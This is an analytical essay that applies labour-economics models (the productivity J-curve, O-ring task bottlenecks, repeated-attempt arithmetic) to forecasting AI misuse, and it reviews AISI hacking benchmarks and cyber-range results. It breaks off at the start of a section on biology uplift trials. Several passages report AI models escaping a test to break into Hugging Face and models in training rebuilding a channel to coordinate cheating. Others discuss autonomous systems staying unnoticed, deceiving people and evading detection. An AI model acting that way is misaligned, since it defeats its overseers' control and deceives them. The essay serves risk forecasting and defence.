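Even where AI is cheaper, a firm often has to clean up its records, retrain staff and redesign procedures before it gains much. *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, studies how this complementary investment affects productivity figures. Official statistics count the hours spent reorganising a firm but mostly leave out what those hours produce.

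A hypothetical firm of 100 people sells 100 units a day. For two years, ten of them prepare the firm for new AI tools, and it sells 90 units a day. Measured output per person falls by 10% because the statistics don't count what those ten people are building, although the firm is as productive as before. In the third year, everyone returns to production under the new procedures, and the firm sells 115 units a day. Measured productivity rises by 28% in that year, but the real gain over the starting point is 15%. On a chart, measured productivity dips and then climbs in the shape of a J.

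Roughly, as a formula:

measured growth − true growth ≈ (s × growth of the hidden capital) − (i × growth of spending on it)

Here s is the share of income that the hidden capital earns, and i is the share of output that firms spend on building it. At first the spending grows quickly while the capital earns little, so measured productivity growth is too low. Later the spending levels off and the capital earns more, so measured growth is too high.

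Flat productivity figures are therefore poor evidence that a technology does not work, because productivity also looks flat while firms are still investing in the technology. Records of misuse could mislead in a similar way. A criminal group that spends six months building AI tools commits fewer crimes in that time, which would look like a lack of interest in AI.

Attackers usually have to invest less. A ransomware group, which locks a victim's files and demands payment, doesn't have to convert patient records or consult a staff council, as a hospital might. It does need servers, internet addresses and a way to launder money. Established groups already have these, but new groups must acquire them, so AI that writes attack code may help existing groups well before it helps new ones form.

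### Bottlenecks in a job

The third explanation concerns tasks that depend on each other. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer described production in which every step has to go well for the result to have any value. He named the theory after the O-ring, the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies the theory to AI, and Imas explains their model step by step in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*

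A job has n tasks, and its output Y is the product of their qualities:

Y = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

The quality of a task is a × (hours spent on it), where a is the worker's productivity. A worker who spreads h hours evenly reaches a quality of q₀ = a × h ÷ n on every task, and output is q₀ to the power n. The firm can then rent machines that do k of the tasks at a fixed quality θ. The worker divides the same hours among the n − k tasks left, and output becomes

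Y = θᵏ × (a × h ÷ (n − k))ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Comparing the two outputs shows how good the machines have to be. Output rises if

θ > q₀ × ((n − k) ÷ n)^((n − k) ÷ k)

When one machine takes over one of a job's five tasks, the factor multiplying q₀ is 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. The worker then has a quarter more time for each of the other four tasks, so a machine that does its task only 41% as well as the worker did leaves output unchanged, before subtracting the machine's rent. This shift of time to the remaining tasks, which Gans and Goldfarb call the focus mechanism, can raise the pay of workers whose jobs are partly automated. Gans and Goldfarb conclude from it that exposure scores overstate displacement when tasks depend on each other.

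Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, found a pattern of this kind in American résumés and job postings. They measured how exposed an occupation's tasks were on average to the AI that the firm had adopted, and how unevenly that exposure was spread across the tasks. In their preferred estimate, a one-standard-deviation increase in average exposure cut the occupation's share of the firm's jobs by about 14%. A one-standard-deviation increase in unevenness raised that share by 8%, because workers could shift their effort to tasks that AI did not affect. The data end in 2023, so they mostly cover older machine learning.

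Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used 300 million records of work at 718 firms, which had adopted AI coding tools at different times. Programmers produced more code, but the firms' software output did not increase as much. With coding agents, the bottleneck was code review. Reviews took longer, and reviewers wrote more comments and sent back a larger share of changes. A firm must find out whether new code will damage its product, but an attacker can often skip review and run the code on the victim's system to see whether it works.

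Bottlenecks can also make adoption sudden. Gans and Goldfarb show that a firm may have to automate several tasks together or none, even if the machines improve smoothly. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, an essay on jobs forecasts, Gans adds that two occupations with the same average exposure can differ greatly depending on whether that exposure is concentrated in a few tasks. The order of tasks also matters, according to *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), because the payoff from automating a step depends on whether AI can also do the steps next to it. The gains therefore arrive only once AI is good enough to handle a longer run of work.

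Imas gives the clearest reason for a jump. Suppose it costs $10 million to automate one task across a company. If 19 other tasks still need the same workers, the company saves only some of their hours. If this is the last task that needs them, the company saves their entire pay, so the return on the investment is far higher. Imas therefore worries more about lorry drivers, whose job is mostly one task, than about management consultants, whose exposure is higher. An attacker who needs a person for only one remaining step has the same incentive to automate it, because an attack that needs no people can run in thousands of copies.

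### Bottlenecks in an attack chain

The numbers in an attack chain multiply in the same way, but they are chances of success instead of qualities. Each figure below is the chance that an attacker completes a step after completing the earlier ones.

| Five steps | Average per step | Chance that the attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| All at 0.5 | 0.50 | 3% |
| All at 0.65 | 0.65 | 12% |
| All at 0.8 | 0.80 | 33% |
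| All at 0.95 | 0.95 | 77% |
| Four at 0.8, one at 0.05 | 0.65 | 2% |

Raising the chance of success at each step from 0.8 to 0.95 more than doubles the chance of a completed attack, even though the increase looks modest on a chart of test scores. A weak step can also be lost in the average. Two of the attacks in the table average 0.65, but one is almost six times as likely to succeed as the other.

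The weak step also determines which AI progress matters. If AI perfects the four strong steps but leaves the fifth at 0.05, the attack succeeds 5% of the time. If AI only raises the fifth step to 0.8, the attack succeeds 33% of the time. A model's average score across the five steps would rise by 0.16 in the first case and 0.15 in the second.

Phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages to steal passwords or money, shows how a rater could judge a step correctly and still get the forecast wrong. ChatGPT made fluent emails very easy to produce from November 2022, but Lukošiūtė and Swanda report that the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable rise in phishing in 2023. An industry group that counts attacks saw a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of Freenom, a programme that gave away internet addresses. Writing the email was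 probably not what limited phishing. Fluency may not help anyway, because some scammers seem to write implausible messages on purpose so that only the most gullible people answer. Lukošiūtė and Swanda also allow that criminals may have been slow to adopt the tools, which two years of data could not rule out.

### When trying again works

A 2% chance of success sounds reassuring until the attacker tries again. If attempts are independent, so that one failure has no bearing on the next, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is

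1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

where p is the chance per attempt. With p at 2.05%, the unrounded figure for the weak chain above, 100 attempts give about an 87% chance. An AI agent that can start 100 attempts in an afternoon turns a poor success rate into a serious threat.

The formula is wrong when every failure has the same cause. Suppose the weak step is obtaining a controlled material, and 0.05 means that one group in twenty has a supplier. A group with a supplier completes the other four steps in 41% of attempts, so it is almost certain to succeed at least once in 100 attempts. A group without one fails all 100. The chance that a randomly chosen group succeeds within 100 attempts is therefore 5%, whereas the formula gives 87%.

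A missing skill holds a group back much as a missing material does, except that people can learn the skill. If no one in the group can keep cells alive in a laboratory, repeating the same mistake a hundred times won't help, but coaching between attempts might. Whether AI can provide that coaching has to be tested, and one laboratory trial with 153 participants found no significant effect.

The focus mechanism also works for attackers, but only on some weak steps. If AI takes over four of five steps, the group can spend five times as many hours on the last one. If that step is persuading an employee to reveal a password, the extra hours might raise its chance of success from 5% to perhaps 25%, and the whole attack would succeed about 10% of the time. Extra hours at a keyboard would not help if the last step were obtaining enriched uranium.

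Forecasters also have to decide what counts as a separate attempt. A hundred attacks on one company through the same flaw will all fail if the company has repaired it. Attacks on a hundred companies are closer to independent, because some companies will not have repaired the flaw. If a hundred groups look for a supplier and each has an independent 5% chance of finding one, the chance that at least one succeeds is over 99%. But if every seller screens customers by the same effective rule, all hundred groups may fail. A single careless seller could supply them all.

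Failed attempts can also lead to arrest. If each one carries a 3% risk of an arrest that ends the campaign, even a group that would never give up has only about a 41% chance of succeeding.

### Firms, criminals, states and autonomous systems

The delays affect different actors very unevenly.

| Delay | Firm | Criminal group | State | Autonomous AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | AI must beat staff, after integration and checking | AI must beat existing tools; novices have little to compare it with | Will often pay well above any commercial return | Needs computing power that somebody else pays for |
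| Complementary investment | Training, records, new procedures | Servers, addresses, money laundering | Laboratories and specialists, often in place already | Software tools and access to a network |
| Procurement and regulation | Often months or years | None | Its own rules, which leaders can waive | None, but its developer may contain it |
| Typical bottleneck | Review and legal responsibility | Access, money, skill | A political decision; materials in some programmes | Physical work; staying unnoticed |
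| Cost of a failed attempt | Lost customers, lawsuits | Low online, apart from the risk of arrest | Exposure and retaliation | Some computing time, until someone intervenes |

Criminals gain most from the third row. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists who expect AI to change the economy slowly, say in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that attackers can do harm without going through slow organisational adoption. A gang has no confidentiality rules to slow it down. The delays in the other rows still apply, because someone who has to buy stolen passwords, pay for AI access under a false name and find a person to collect the money has a budget and suppliers, as a small firm does.

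States differ from one another as much as they differ from criminals. CSIS compares a harmful outcome to a gate and an actor's resources to a ladder, to which AI adds rungs. David Allison and Stephen Herzog, whose 2025 paper CSIS summarises, think AI could help a government that already has a civilian nuclear industry to plan enrichment, simulate designs, buy parts and pass on specialist knowledge. But states are also large organisations, and their own rules can slow them down. The US Defense Department, for example, requires that autonomous weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which slows adoption in a way that gangs don't face. A government that wants deniable sabotage may follow few such rules, and fear of retaliation may then delay the attack more than any lack of ability.

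An autonomous system does not have to wait for anyone to adopt it. The models that broke into Hugging Face already had computing power, tools and a goal from OpenAI's test, and lacked only a way out. According to a timeline that CSIS cites, OpenAI had earlier closed a channel that models in training used to coordinate their cheating, and the models rebuilt it within days. They could retry with almost no effort. If an autonomous system's plan required laboratory work, it would face the same physical bottlenecks as a human's plan, and the system would also have to hire or deceive a person to do the work.

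For attacks on computer networks, the delay between a capability becoming available and its use can be close to zero for an autonomous system, short for an established criminal group and longer for a newcomer. For pathogens and nuclear weapons, the delay depends mostly on whether the attacker already has the necessary laboratory.

### Average adoption and the first capable users

Labour forecasts add up output across firms, whereas forecasts of danger depend on the chance that at least one attack succeeds, which can be high even when few people adopt a tool. If 1% of 10,000 equally sized firms adopt an AI tool that raises each adopter's output by 30%, total output rises by only 0.3%, which would be hard to notice in economic statistics. If 1% of 10,000 people willing to attack a hospital adopt a tool that gives each user an independent 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of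 those 100 users succeeds is about 87%.

Adoption is equally low in both cases, but one successful attack may be enough to cause severe harm. However, far fewer than 10,000 people may want to do something catastrophic, and the first to adopt AI may be skilled attackers who would have succeeded without it. A forecaster needs to know how many people are willing to attack and how much AI would help each kind of person, and labour data provide neither figure.

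One result from labour economics helps explain how AI could change the number of possible attackers. Gans summarises work by David Autor and Neil Thompson on which tasks technology removes from a job. If software automates the routine part, such as an accounting clerk's bookkeeping, the remaining work is harder and fewer people qualify for it. If it automates the expert part, more people can do what remains, so employment may rise while wages fall. In an attack chain, AI that handles the tedious steps makes experts faster, while AI that handles the expert step enlarges the pool of possible attackers, but an exposure score would be the same in both cases.

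Most people who defend networks work in firms, schools and public agencies, so all the delays apply to them. Suppose criminals will be able to find a certain kind of flaw with AI from June 2027. A hospital that starts using AI to look for such flaws in March 2027 can repair them first, and criminals will have to wait for a stronger model. A hospital that needs until 2028 for budget approval, a privacy review and staff training is open to attack from June 2027. Slow adoption by defenders therefore brings forward the harm from break-ins, even though slow adoption delays job losses.

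Defenders have to fix flaws as well as find them. CSIS reports that the systems in a US government contest for AI security tools found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software but produced 11 patches. The owners of every machine that runs the software then have to install each patch, and they have diffusion lags of their own. Defenders do have advantages, such as being able to examine their own systems from the inside. After the intrusion, Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days.

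### The "normal technology" argument

The best-known case for slow change is Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor. They argue that the invention of AI methods, the development of products, and adoption by people and organisations each happen at their own speed. They expect the large economic effects to take decades, however quickly laboratories improve their models.

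Their evidence includes about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as scoring the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. They also point to a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. Although 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, its use accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours.

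*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from AI Futures Project, which also published the rapid-progress scenario *AI 2027*, argues that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious users, when the most aggressive ones set the pace of adoption. Hospitals may be slow to buy prediction tools, but the reply cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without asking their institution. It also rejects hours of use as a measure of importance, because one short session can shape a major decision.

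The labour-market evidence so far favours Narayanan and Kapoor, since employment has changed little despite wide use of AI. For attacks, the reply is more accurate. An attacker is more like the doctor with a private chatbot than the hospital's purchasing department, and may need only a few hours of use.

Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree about attackers, and readers who take their essay as reassurance about misuse confuse two arguments. Their later Knight First Amendment Institute essay bases its forecast for jobs on the speed of diffusion, but its argument about misuse rests on the balance between attack and defence and on resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover. They point out that automated tools, which anyone could download, have found software flaws faster than any person for years, and that defenders gained most from them. They concede that the early internet years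 went badly for a while, when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk now.

They wrote that essay in answer to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts that the labour market will change slowly but doesn't share their calm about safety. By their account, Thompson thinks AI is abnormal because dangerous abilities emerge that even its developers did not foresee, and that this could justify stopping companies from selling some products. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that such bans gain little time, because open-weight models match the best closed ones within months, and that one cheaper training method could undo them. They prefer to strengthen defences at later steps, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA and paying people to report software flaws. On the arithmetic above, DNA screening is a good defence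 against biological attacks, because an attacker who can't get a necessary material will fail however often they try, while a slightly less helpful chatbot only lowers the odds of each attempt.

The deeper disagreement is about AI that improves AI. The AI Futures Project wrote in mid-2025 that this would begin within two to ten years and make most arguments about bottlenecks irrelevant. It expected the most important adopters to be AI companies, governments and armed forces, and noted that an AI company can adopt its own newest model with little delay. Narayanan and Kapoor had already answered part of this by arguing that risks come mainly from deployment, so faster research alone would not bring harm much closer. The Hugging Face break-in is hard to reconcile with that view, because the models involved were still being tested internally.

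Narayanan (2026) has since added a condition in *What will be left for us to work on?*, saying that the framework holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as self-improving AI. In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, called AI transformative and said they expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. They still think that human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects. On self-improvement, they cite their own test, in which expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers that AI agents had written. They plan to repeat the test as models improve. They also criticise people who name a bottleneck without asking whether it could be eased, for example whether clinical trials that hold up new medicines could be faster. Likewise, a forecast that relies on a bottleneck in an attack chain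 needs an estimate of how long that bottleneck will last.

Their answer on misuse has a weakness. It relies on resilience, which requires legislatures, agencies, hospitals and software companies to change how they work, and their own theory implies that these organisations will change slowly. They concede that the US government's record on resilience is underwhelming, and blame veto points that have accumulated over years. For example, the government issued a framework for DNA screening in 2023 and was due to update it by August 2025, but CSIS found the update still unfinished about a year later.

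## Tests of AI models on workplace tasks and on hacking tasks

Forecasts based on exposure scores depend on a rater's opinion of what AI can do. Researchers can instead measure what AI can do by giving a model the task and grading the result. A team at MIT has done this for ordinary work, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has done it for hacking. If AI improved at ordinary work and hacking at the same rate, forecasters could use progress on ordinary work, which is safe to study, to estimate progress on hacking.

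### How the MIT team chose and graded tasks

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, started from the 18,786 tasks in O\*NET. They asked GPT-4 which tasks a language model could shorten by at least 10%, and kept those 11,768 (63%). The rubric of Eloundou and colleagues sets a much higher bar of 50%. GPT-5 then wrote examples of about 150 words for each task. Each example had to include all the information needed to solve it and be solvable with a written answer alone. The July 2026 version covers 6,648 tasks and 12,078 examples.

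Five models from a pool of 41 released between June 2023 and August 2025 answered each example in at most 700 words. The graders were Americans with at least six months' experience in the occupation, and the team did not tell them that AI had written the answers. They first confirmed that the example was realistic, then scored each answer from 1 to 9 by how a manager would judge it. A score of 7 means the answer is usable without edits, 8 means it is as good as an average worker's, and 9 means it is better than an average worker's. In more than 60,000 gradings, 60% of answers scored at least 7, 50% at least 8, and 27% scored 9.

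These percentages describe only the written part of work. Models did best in installation, maintenance and repair, where 69% of answers were usable, and worst in legal work, where 50% were. The screening helps explain this order, because a model could pass by writing a repair procedure without having to carry it out.

The rule that each example must contain all the necessary information would distort a test of hacking even more. Attackers have to find out how a network is built, but in the MIT format they would get a half-page description of it and write a plan, and a grader would have to guess whether the plan works.

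### The logistic curve

Mertens and colleagues then asked how success depends on the length of a task, measured by how long a person needs for it. They fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that keeps every predicted success rate between 0% and 100%. For usable answers from all 41 models it is

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = 1.02 − 0.27 × log₁₀(T)

where p is the chance of a usable answer and T is the human time in minutes. The fraction p ÷ (1 − p) is the odds of success, so a 60% chance means odds of 1.5 to 1. Each time a task gets ten times longer, log₁₀(T) rises by 1 and the odds fall by about a quarter. If the harbour registrar's letter takes 30 minutes, the curve gives a 65% chance of a usable draft. For an annual report that takes 50 hours, a hundred times as long, it still gives 52%.

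Tests of software skills have produced a much steeper curve. When Mertens and colleagues applied their method to data from METR, which had timed people on research and programming tasks, the slope was −1.08 instead of −0.27. The table shows what each slope implies for a hypothetical model that succeeds at 60% of one-hour tasks.

| Human time for the task | Success with the workplace slope (−0.27) | Success with the software slope (−1.08) |
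|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 66% | 82% |
| 1 hour | 60% | 60% |
| 10 hours | 53% | 34% |
| 100 hours | 47% | 15% |

The paper's title refers to this difference. If the curve is flat, a better model improves on short and long tasks together, like a rising tide. If the curve is steep, shorter tasks become feasible while long ones stay out of reach, and workers whose tasks are next may get little warning.

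Newer models in the survey improved by about the same amount on tasks of every length. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the best models went from 60% to just over 70% on tasks that take a person an hour and a half. Their odds of success rose from 1.5 to about 2.33, multiplying by roughly 1.42 each year. Five more years at that pace would bring the odds to about 13.5, a success rate of 93%. Mertens and colleagues extend the trend this way for tasks of all lengths and project that by 2030 models will produce usable answers to most of them 88% to 97% of the time. They call this an upper bound because growth in computing power may slow.

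Mertens and colleagues found that the length of task models could do at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, while the success rate itself rose by only 8 to 10 percentage points a year. Both figures can be true because success falls so slowly as tasks get longer that a small rise in the success rate corresponds to a huge increase in task length. With the steeper slope for software tasks, the same yearly gain in the odds of success would give a doubling time of almost 11 months. Doubling times for different kinds of work therefore can't be compared unless the slopes are similar, and Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates.

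### Time horizons for hacking

AISI reports its hacking results as time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human expert time, that it completes at a stated success rate. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, describes the calculation. Each task is self-contained and requires the model to find and exploit a weakness in a target system. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It then measures how often a model succeeds at tasks of different lengths and estimates the length at which the model would succeed 80% of the time.

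For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, that length was 16 minutes. The best models in the MIT survey did not get beyond about five minutes at 80%, though the two grading methods are very different. AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), which keeps results comparable over the years but understates what a model can do with more tokens.

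In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, when models trained to reason at length appeared. The estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends by a wide margin.

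Someone who had relied on the trends would have been years out. The longest task in the set takes an expert 12 hours, which is 45 times Sonnet 4.5's horizon, or about five and a half doublings. Counting from September 2025, models would have reached 80% on such tasks around May 2029 at the slower rate and around November 2027 at the faster one. By May 2026, Mythos Preview had completed all six tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. (Sonnet 4.5 was not the best hacker among the models of its time. Starting from a model with twice its horizon would bring the two dates forward by 8 and 4.7 months, which still leaves both too late.)

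The test can no longer measure models this strong. A horizon is the task length at which a model's success rate drops to 80%, so it can't be calculated for a model that passes the longest tasks every time. AISI could not calculate horizons without the token limit. Six long tasks are also a small sample, and few experts have been timed on them. In May, AISI didn't know whether the two models were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

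### Simulated company networks

Separate tasks leave out much of what makes an attack hard, such as choosing a route, carrying information from one step to the next and recovering from mistakes. AISI tests these skills with cyber ranges, simulated computer networks on which models practise attacks. *The Last Ones* imitates a company network of about 20 machines and takes 32 steps to complete. Another range, *Cooling Tower*, imitates an industrial control system.

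The first results suggested gradual improvement. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's paper on these ranges, compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With a budget of 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed on the company network rose from 1.7 to 9.8 over that period. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59% and required no skill from the person running the model. The best single run reached step 22, and no model finished.

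The rows below give what happened next. AISI used larger token budgets for the later tests.

| Results published | Range | Model | Runs that completed the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | *The Last Ones* | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | *The Last Ones* | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | *Cooling Tower* | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | *Zero Energy* | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
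| December 2026 | *Zero Energy* | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| December 2026 | *Zero Energy* | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

*Zero Energy* is the hardest of these networks. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), it has stronger security controls than *The Last Ones*, and its builders did not deliberately leave a way in. The models were given a goal and administrative control of the fictional company's research systems, but no further help. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI had spent five months building the network. Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI had expected the test to last "for a lot longer".

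Both successful models and the one that failed came from OpenAI. GPT-6 Astra's record excludes a twelfth run, which a technical fault cut short. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the newer model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

Several test conditions favoured the models. AISI switched off the safeguards that make the public versions refuse or limit help with hacking. A configuration error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended, although they still had no login details. Zorz adds that AISI turned off one built-in Windows protection for technical reasons and that the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 on. The results therefore show what the models can do from a foothold inside a small network. They are weaker evidence of how well the models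 can get in from outside, and the next version of the range will test the two separately.

All these results rely on rough estimates of how long the tasks take people. AISI's paper estimated that an expert would need about 14 hours for *The Last Ones*, but AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, put it at roughly 20. An error of that size in a time horizon would shift a forecast by about two and a half months at the February doubling rate, which is much less than the error of a year and a half or more in the trends themselves.

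### Separate tasks and whole projects

Scores have also jumped suddenly on a test of ordinary work that uses whole projects. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) gives AI agents real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, and measures how often judges consider the result at least as good as the freelancer's. In October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

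The 2.5% result came months after the newest models in the MIT survey, where half of all answers were as good as an average worker's. Much of the gap probably arises because the 2.5% is for whole projects, and a project, like an attack chain, can fail because of one weak part. Projects also require agents to open files, use software and keep the parts consistent, which the MIT examples excluded by design.

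Progress was also faster on freelance projects than in the MIT survey. If the odds of success on these projects had grown at the survey's rate, the success rate would have risen from 2.5% to about 3.6% by November 2026. The upper bound that Mertens and colleagues put on their projection now looks doubtful, at least for this kind of work. The newest model they tested dates from August 2025, so the survey doesn't cover the year in which agents improved most on these projects.

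Hacking tests show the same divide. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol on separate tasks. Sol averaged 94% on tasks that simulate network attacks and 85% on finding and exploiting flaws, while GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on both. The two models differed much more on *Zero Energy*, where one failed every time and the other succeeded in every completed run.

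A forecaster who rates each step of an attack separately could miss a large rise in the chance of completing the whole attack, because small gains at each step multiply. Success may also depend partly on abilities that no separate task measures, such as planning. AISI notes that when a model stalls partway through a cyber range, one cannot tell from the record whether it lacked a hacking skill or lost track of a long task.

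### Would the workplace curve have predicted the hacking curve?

A forecast based on the workplace numbers would have been badly wrong. Suppose that in February 2026 the best model had an undetected 1% chance of completing *The Last Ones*. If its odds had grown by a factor of 1.42 a year, as in the MIT survey, it would have needed about 14 years to reach the 60% success rate that Mythos Preview had by May.

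Mertens and colleagues would not have recommended that calculation, since their slopes vary a good deal even between lawful jobs. The slope is −0.39 for personal care and service, −0.34 for engineering, and −0.14 for office and administrative support. In about half of the 22 job families, the team could not distinguish the slope from zero. If a curve for engineering tasks does not fit office tasks, there is little reason to expect it to fit hacking tasks.

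Choosing the most similar job family would not have helped either. Computer and mathematical work, which includes information security, has a slope of −0.29, almost the same as the average for all work. METR's software tasks require the same kind of skill, but their slope is nearly four times as steep, so the subject is unlikely to be the main cause of the gap. Mertens and colleagues ruled out several other causes. Excluding METR's shortest tasks left its slope at −0.99, and errors in the reported times could explain the gap only if the typical error were a factor of 5.5. They think the gap most likely comes from the kind of task, because METR's tasks have definite right answers and theirs often do not.

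Their paper also proposes a theory of what makes a curve steep. Success falls quickly with task length if longer tasks have many more steps that a model must complete in sequence without a fatal mistake, and slowly if they mostly add more of the same, such as extra chapters in a report. Attacks consist largely of steps that depend on earlier ones, so the theory implies a steep curve for hacking. A forecaster could have used it to correctly predict the curve's shape, though not its timing, before running any dangerous test.

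Hacking is also easier to train a model to do than office work. A program can check whether a model has taken control of a simulated machine, so the developer can run many thousands of attempts and reward the ones that worked without people grading them. Grading a letter to a bereaved client takes an experienced reader, and readers disagree. This difference probably explains part of the faster progress in hacking, but none of these tests isolates its effect. Researchers could test it by comparing office tasks that software can check, such as reconciling accounts, with ones that it cannot. Easy checking does not guarantee fast progress, though. Irregular could score how well models evade detection, but GPT-6 Astra got 52% on that measure, almost the same as Sol's 51%.

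Software engineering tasks would have been a better guide to hacking ability than office tasks. Like hacking tasks, they have checkable answers and require many steps. AISI calculates from METR's data that the 80% time horizon for software doubled every 4.2 months from late 2024, close to AISI's own estimate of 4.7 months for hacking. Software tests are also less dangerous to run and publish. But these estimates cover the period before Mythos Preview, and software tests that track the overall trend may still miss sudden jumps in hacking ability.

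Averages can also hide jumps. Success rates in the MIT survey rose by 8 to 10 points a year, which could mean that models became slightly more reliable at every task, or that about one task in eleven switched from certain failure to certain success. The survey can't distinguish these cases because each model answered an example only once. The two cases would affect an employer with thousands of tasks about equally, but if a danger depends on one particular task, a switch could shorten the warning period to a single model release. AISI's repeated runs on *Zero Energy* look like a switch, while the mixed results on *The Last Ones* show that some models pass through a stage of partial success.

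### What the test networks leave out

AISI's ranges test whether a model can reach its goal, but mostly do not test whether anyone would notice. AISI says that, as of July 2026, the ranges had no active defenders, little defensive software and no penalty for setting off alerts. *Zero Energy* added automated protection on its machines, but no security team to investigate and respond. Thesis9 points out that the result therefore does not show whether a model could stay hidden, keep its access or do real damage on a live network.

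An attack's duration matters more when defenders are active. If defenders had a 5% chance of discovering and stopping the attack in each hour, an attack of 15.4 hours, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra, would succeed about 45% of the time. At GPT-6 Astra's median of 42.6 hours, the figure would be 11%. The 5% is invented, and a real attacker might work slowly to avoid notice. But both models succeeded in every attempt on the range, so their success rates there don't show a difference that could matter a great deal elsewhere. Irregular's flat scores for evasion are another reason to expect a smaller gain against active defenders than the range results suggest.

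*Zero Energy* is also smaller than most company networks and has no cloud services, real users or forgotten old systems. A model has less to search through, which makes an attack easier, but it also has fewer neglected machines to exploit and no employees to deceive, which makes an attack harder. According to Thesis9, AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling" because larger budgets or better supporting software could improve them. Zorz adds that AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

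Whether a model counts as dangerous under its developer's own rules also depends on how well protected the target is. OpenAI places a model at its highest cyber level, "Critical", if it can, for example, plan and carry out new kinds of attack on "hardened targets" when given only a general goal. AISI thinks its results support that rating for both Astra models. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Both findings can be correct if Irregular's targets were better protected than AISI's network, but then "hardened" is too broad a term to define a threshold. To forecast when models will reach the Critical level, forecasters need a description of the target that two testing teams would apply in the same way.

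Many real victims have weaker defences than *Zero Energy*, so easy ranges are more realistic than they look. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the AI-assisted attacks Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen since September 2026 exploit known weaknesses. *The Last Ones*, which models first completed in April, may be the more relevant test for a small firm with no overnight monitoring.

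The safeguards that AISI switched off protect such firms only while attackers depend on models that a developer controls. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it without supervision and often remove its safeguards. In July 2026, AISI found that the best open-weight models matched the hacking performance of closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was 6 to 10 months. If the 4-to-7-month gap held, an open-weight model could match GPT-6.2 Astra between March and June 2027. AISI warns that the gap does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the recent jumps. On *The Last Ones*, GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model AISI tested, kept up with Claude Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled.

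## Trials of whether AI helps people do dangerous biology

A model can carry out a hacking attack without a person, but in biology somebody still has to handle the cells and liquids. A model's test scores therefore don't show how much it would help that person. Researchers measure this help, called uplift, in controlled trials that compare people using a model with people who have only the internet.

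Researchers had reason to run these trials because AI models were scoring well on written tests. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions from their own specialities, according to METR (2026). A rater who knew that result would probably have marked laboratory troubleshooting as highly exposed to AI.

### Novices at a computer

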